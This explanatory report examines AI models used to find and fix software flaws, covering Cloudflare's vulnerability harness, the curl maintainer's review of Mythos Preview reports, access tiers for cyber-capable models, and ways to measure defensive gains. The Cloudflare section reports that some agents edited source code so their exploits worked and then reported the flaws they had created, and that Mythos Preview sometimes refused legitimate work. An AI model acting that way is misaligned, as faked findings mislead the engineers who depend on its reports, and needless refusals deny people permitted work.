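By June, Cloudflare's harness covered 128 repositories. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports 20,799 raw candidates, of which about 12,057 passed the first validation. Findings from another harness brought the pool to 13,841. Removing 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or filed against the wrong code left 7,245 for engineers to act on. These results can't be credited to Mythos Preview alone, because Cloudflare switches between models and uses one to find flaws and another to check them.

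The share of candidates that failed validation fell from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare attributes to giving its agents better background information. If the validator remained equally strict, this improvement came more from the harness than from a stronger model. Cloudflare doesn't claim to know what share of its flaws it has found. A single run of its original prompt found only about half of what several runs found.

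Some agents also cheated by editing the source code so that their exploits worked, then reporting the flaw they had created. Cloudflare now requires each proof of concept to run on the unmodified code. Mythos Preview sometimes refused legitimate work, although Anthropic had supplied it without the usual extra safeguards. It once declined to examine a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment.

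Repair remained the slowest part. A few of the model's patches fixed the flaw but broke something else, a mistake that PatchBench and PVBench also found in the laboratory. Cloudflare now tests the code before and after applying each patch, and a person must approve the patch. In what the company calls a realistic benchmark, the system takes about 14 hours to propose 80 fixes for a repository of 30,000 lines. The ten most urgent fixes take five days to reach production, and the rest take 15 to 20 days. Even at a company with skilled staff and full control of its code, most of the time is spent on review and careful release. Cloudflare doesn't give times from before it had the harness, so these figures don't show how much faster it has become.

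### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. He was supposed to get access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation but never did, so someone else ran the model on curl and sent him the report. He writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about 20 other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

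Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs, though he acknowledges that those tools came first and had easier bugs to find. Curl is also among the most thoroughly examined C programs, and this was a single scan, so his experience is good evidence that Mythos Preview couldn't find many serious flaws in very well-kept code, but weak evidence about ordinary code. He also thinks AI tools in general find far more flaws than traditional code analysers.

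Cloudflare and Stenberg reached different conclusions, but both found that other models catch many of the same flaws and needed people to decide which findings mattered. The main difference is that Cloudflare used a staged harness to filter thousands of candidate flaws in code that had probably received less scrutiny.

Stenberg's later experience was worse. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic and analysed 34. Of those 34, Infosecurity Magazine reports that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity, and VulnCheck reports that the other nine were still undecided. The reports came after Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and check the findings themselves. This reduces the work for Anthropic's reviewers, who had examined about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates by early October, but leaves more of it to maintainers.

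### Who gets the strongest models

Differential access means giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a capable model than others get. *Asymmetry by Design*, the 2025 report that paired offensive skills with defensive ones, proposed three levels. Developers would promote access to low-risk capabilities so that as many defenders as possible use them, and manage access to riskier ones by checking who the user is. They would deny access to the most dangerous capabilities by default, with exceptions for trusted defenders who need time to prepare.

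Project Glasswing is closest to the third level, since the public got no access and partners had to meet security requirements. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes restrictions for users who verify their identity, is an example of managed access. GPT-6 Astra combines the two levels. Ordinary customers can use the model, but OpenAI at first reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. It plans to widen access through its Daybreak programme.

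In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, which would end the partners' head start. By November, about halfway through that period, roughly 4,500 reported open-source flaws had no known patch. Anthropic plans to cut the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline might push maintainers to act faster, but if they can't, details of more unpatched flaws would become public.

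Anthropic chose partners whose software matters to many people, and estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Choosing them is a sensible way to spread the benefit, because one fix at a large supplier can protect all its customers. The benefit is small for organisations that install updates slowly, unless the suppliers can update their systems for them.

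The measurements behind these decisions mostly concern attack. Anthropic pointed to Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, AISI tested it on simulated attacks, and OpenAI defines its Critical level by attack skills. Finding flaws also helps defenders, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a score for repair, hardening or triage alongside these results. Reflection AI's safety chapter on Beam lacks one too. Such scores matter more now that repair is the bottleneck, because a model that finds twice as many flaws but repairs no more of them would mostly add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws.

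### Measuring a gain in the field

The most direct measure of a defensive gain is the time from a report to an installed fix. Anthropic's dashboard stops at the release of the patch, so it leaves out the wait for installation, which probably does the most harm. Even if the full time were measured, it would be hard to credit an improvement to AI, because a company that adopts a new model often hires staff and speeds up its release process at the same time. The number of patches doesn't measure speed either. Palo Alto Networks found and fixed more flaws when it put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, but each fix may not have arrived sooner.

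The share of reports that are valid is easier to count, but it depends on who judges them. Anthropic's figure is 94.2%, while curl had confirmed six of 25 decided reports (24%) by November. Anthropic's reviewers count a bug as valid even if it is already known or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, while curl counts only what its own team considers a vulnerability. The reports also went through different amounts of checking. For comparison, 73 of 477 reports (about 15%) to curl's bug bounty were valid, according to an older post on daniel.haxx.se. The underlying rate may have risen since then, but 25 reports are too few to be sure, and curl has fewer easy flaws left to find.

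Records of maintainers' hours would show whether AI saves work or merely moves it, but hardly anyone keeps them, and volunteers have little reason to. The available signs are mixed. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly, but Stenberg found that AI tools explain flaws well, which should shorten the work on each real one. To measure the net effect, a project would have to log time spent on both false reports and repairs, ideally for similar reports with and without an AI tool.

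Controlled studies of security staff are rare. In the best-known trials, run in 2023 and 2024, Microsoft randomly gave some participants its Security Copilot assistant for tasks such as summarising an incident and analysing a script. Experienced professionals with the assistant were 22% faster and 7% more accurate than those without it. Random assignment makes this better evidence of uplift than any account from Project Glasswing, but Microsoft was testing its own product on short exercises, with models that are now several generations behind.

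The newer comparisons are before-and-after figures without a control group. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The stronger model probably explains much of that, but Mozilla's staff also had more practice by then and may have searched longer. Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks claimed frontier models did the equivalent of a year of penetration testing in under three weeks. This is the company's own estimate of effort, and it doesn't measure whether security improved.

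The number of break-ins prevented would be the best measure, but it is the hardest to observe because nobody can see the attack that a patch stopped. Sometimes a single case is clear, as when Mythos Preview helped staff at a bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account. To know whether a patch prevented a break-in, an evaluator would have to know whether an attacker would have found the flaw and used it against that organisation. Mosk found that firms with early access disclosed more flaws without a rise in exploitation. This is encouraging, but firms that get early access may also be better at protecting themselves.

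A randomised trial could solve this problem, but it would have to be large. Suppose 2% of companies suffer a serious break-in each year and a model would cut that to 1%. A trial would need about 2,300 companies with the model and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Project Glasswing has about 200 partners, and Anthropic chose them for their importance, not at random.
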